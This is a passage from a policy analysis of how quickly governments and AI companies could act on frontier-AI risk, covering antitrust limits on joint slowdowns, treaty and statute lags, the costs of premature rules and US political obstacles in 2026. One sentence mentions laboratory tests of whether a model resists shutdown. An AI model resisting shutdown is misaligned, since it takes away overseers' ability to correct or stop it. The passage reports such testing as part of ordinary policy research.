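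Companies could act before any law passes. Amodei wrote in September that they should set standards together because "passing laws can take time", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026) warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown as an illegal agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions offer only partial protection, so the companies may need help from the government or a new exemption from Congress. Waiting for either would delay the slowdown too. A company can slow down alone without this legal risk, but it may lose customers to its rivals.

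### What longer timelines would solve

If dangerous AI arrives after 2030, slow routes to binding rules become useful again. With a deadline of December 2045, a warning in June 2035 could lead to a treaty in time, even one as slow as the Convention on Nuclear Safety, provided that the treaty worked at once. In the illustration without a crisis, the chance of acting in time rises to 92% if the deadline is eight years away.

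Longer timelines help only if governments use the extra years. If half of all warnings never lead to a measure, the figure for eight years is 46%. Asbestos regulators had decades, and workers still died because officials did not act on what they knew. Longer timelines also would not stop AI-assisted cyberattacks in the meantime.

Governments also have to choose before they know which deadline is right. Suppose a government waits two years for better evidence before it starts. If the deadline is December 2028, its chance of acting in time through the ordinary process falls from 28% to zero. If the deadline is December 2034, the chance falls only from 92% to 84%, and the extra evidence may lead to a better rule. A government that considers both dates plausible therefore has good reason to start now on measures it would want in either case, and to leave the expensive ones until it knows more.

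### The harm from acting too soon

Early rules may target the wrong danger. Amodei argues in his June essay that in 2023 and 2024, nobody knew exactly how AI risks would appear or how to test for them, so detailed laws might have created pointless paperwork and missed the most serious risks. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first, and in June 2026 Amodei said it was time for binding safety tests. This evidence-first approach meant a later start on the binding rules, which Congress still had not passed in December.

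Rules written now could age in the same way. A Lawfare article points out that many state and federal proposals treat AI as a static, uniform technology, so their definitions may not fit future models. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI's cybersecurity abilities double every five months. At that rate, they would double about eight times in the 41 months that a federal statute with agency rules takes. This supports letting regulators update definitions quickly, but it does not show that a later statute would fit any better, because its drafters would face the same problem with the next models.

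A hurried emergency measure may also have a lasting effect on who controls AI. In *Locked Down*, Leicht observes that the US government often half-reverses its improvised restrictions, "but something usually sticks". He worries that information and power will gradually concentrate in the national security agencies. The Fable 5 order partly fits this pattern. The ban lasted less than three weeks, but Anthropic afterwards promised the government earlier access to its strongest models.

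Fist and his co-authors, who work on technology policy, are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm. They still want the government to prepare now, because the risks could be severe and because a public backlash might otherwise produce badly reasoned rules, such as broad bans on new data centres. They look for measures that have few downsides if the danger turns out to be small and that do not disadvantage more careful developers. Their 23 recommendations meet these criteria and cover areas such as transparency, technology for verifying agreements, and the government's own expertise.

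The danger of hasty rules is therefore a good reason to avoid permanent, detailed ones while the evidence is thin, but not to delay cheap steps such as hiring evaluators or requiring incident reports. An emergency power is harder to defend because officials can abuse it. But without one, they may stretch an old law, as they did in June, with fewer safeguards.

### When another finding changes little

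A new finding shortens the recognition lag only if officials do not already accept the risk. If they do, the delay has other causes. For example, more than 12 of the RAISE Act's 22 months fall between the governor's signature and the start date, and more evidence of danger would not shorten that period unless legislators changed the date.

In Washington, the main obstacle in late 2026 seems to be the decision lag. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September proposal, while President Trump rejected a slowdown. China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Trump may not believe the danger is serious, or he may believe it is but care more about winning. New evidence is more likely to change his mind in the first case than in the second.

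In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans already want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate. Overriding a veto would be harder, because dozens of Republicans would have to join the Democrats. New evidence could change the law if it persuaded those Republicans or the president. Making worried voters slightly more worried would probably change it only if they then put pressure on those same politicians.

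Different evidence may persuade different politicians. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing the weights of American models, the files that contain everything a model has learned. He expects wide support in Congress for requiring companies to protect their weights before they train stronger models. Proof of such a theft might therefore achieve more in this Congress than another laboratory test of whether a model resists shutdown. But it could also lead members to conclude that America should build faster, so alarming findings will not necessarily help people who want a slowdown.

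Wiblin also sees ways around a veto. Some measures, such as stronger controls on chip exports, might attract enough Republican votes to override one, and Congress could attach others to bills the president needs to sign. Narrow measures are more likely than a general limit on training to pass by either route.

### Evidence that keeps its value late

Late evidence is most useful when it meets the legal test for using a power that already exists. If the FRONTIER Act were law, for example, an evaluator's report on a particular model could lead to a halt within days, but a general study showing that future models might be dangerous could not, however good it was.

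Findings about which safety methods work also remain useful, because they can shorten the effect time after a rule is in force. Gan considers a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk below a cap and to delay development by no more than a year. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises. If the regulator can rule out productivity below 69% of Gan's assumption, a policy can keep both, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If the regulator can rule out productivity below 100% of the assumption, the loss falls to 4.1%. Better measurements of safety research could therefore greatly reduce customers' losses under a strict rule, even after the rule has passed.

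Late evidence that a model is safe is also useful. A government can end a halt sooner if tests show that a company has fixed the fault, and officials may be more willing to order a halt if they know they can end it quickly. Evidence that the other side is keeping its word is likewise useful during an international pause, even if it comes late.

This evidence has to reach someone who can use it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. It used public information up to August 2026, so it could have missed confidential arrangements. For harms that are widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends that governments test models before release and set capability thresholds in advance. In a country with neither thresholds nor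 a reporting system, officials might learn of a near miss from the press and then have to decide what it means, who is responsible and what the law allows.
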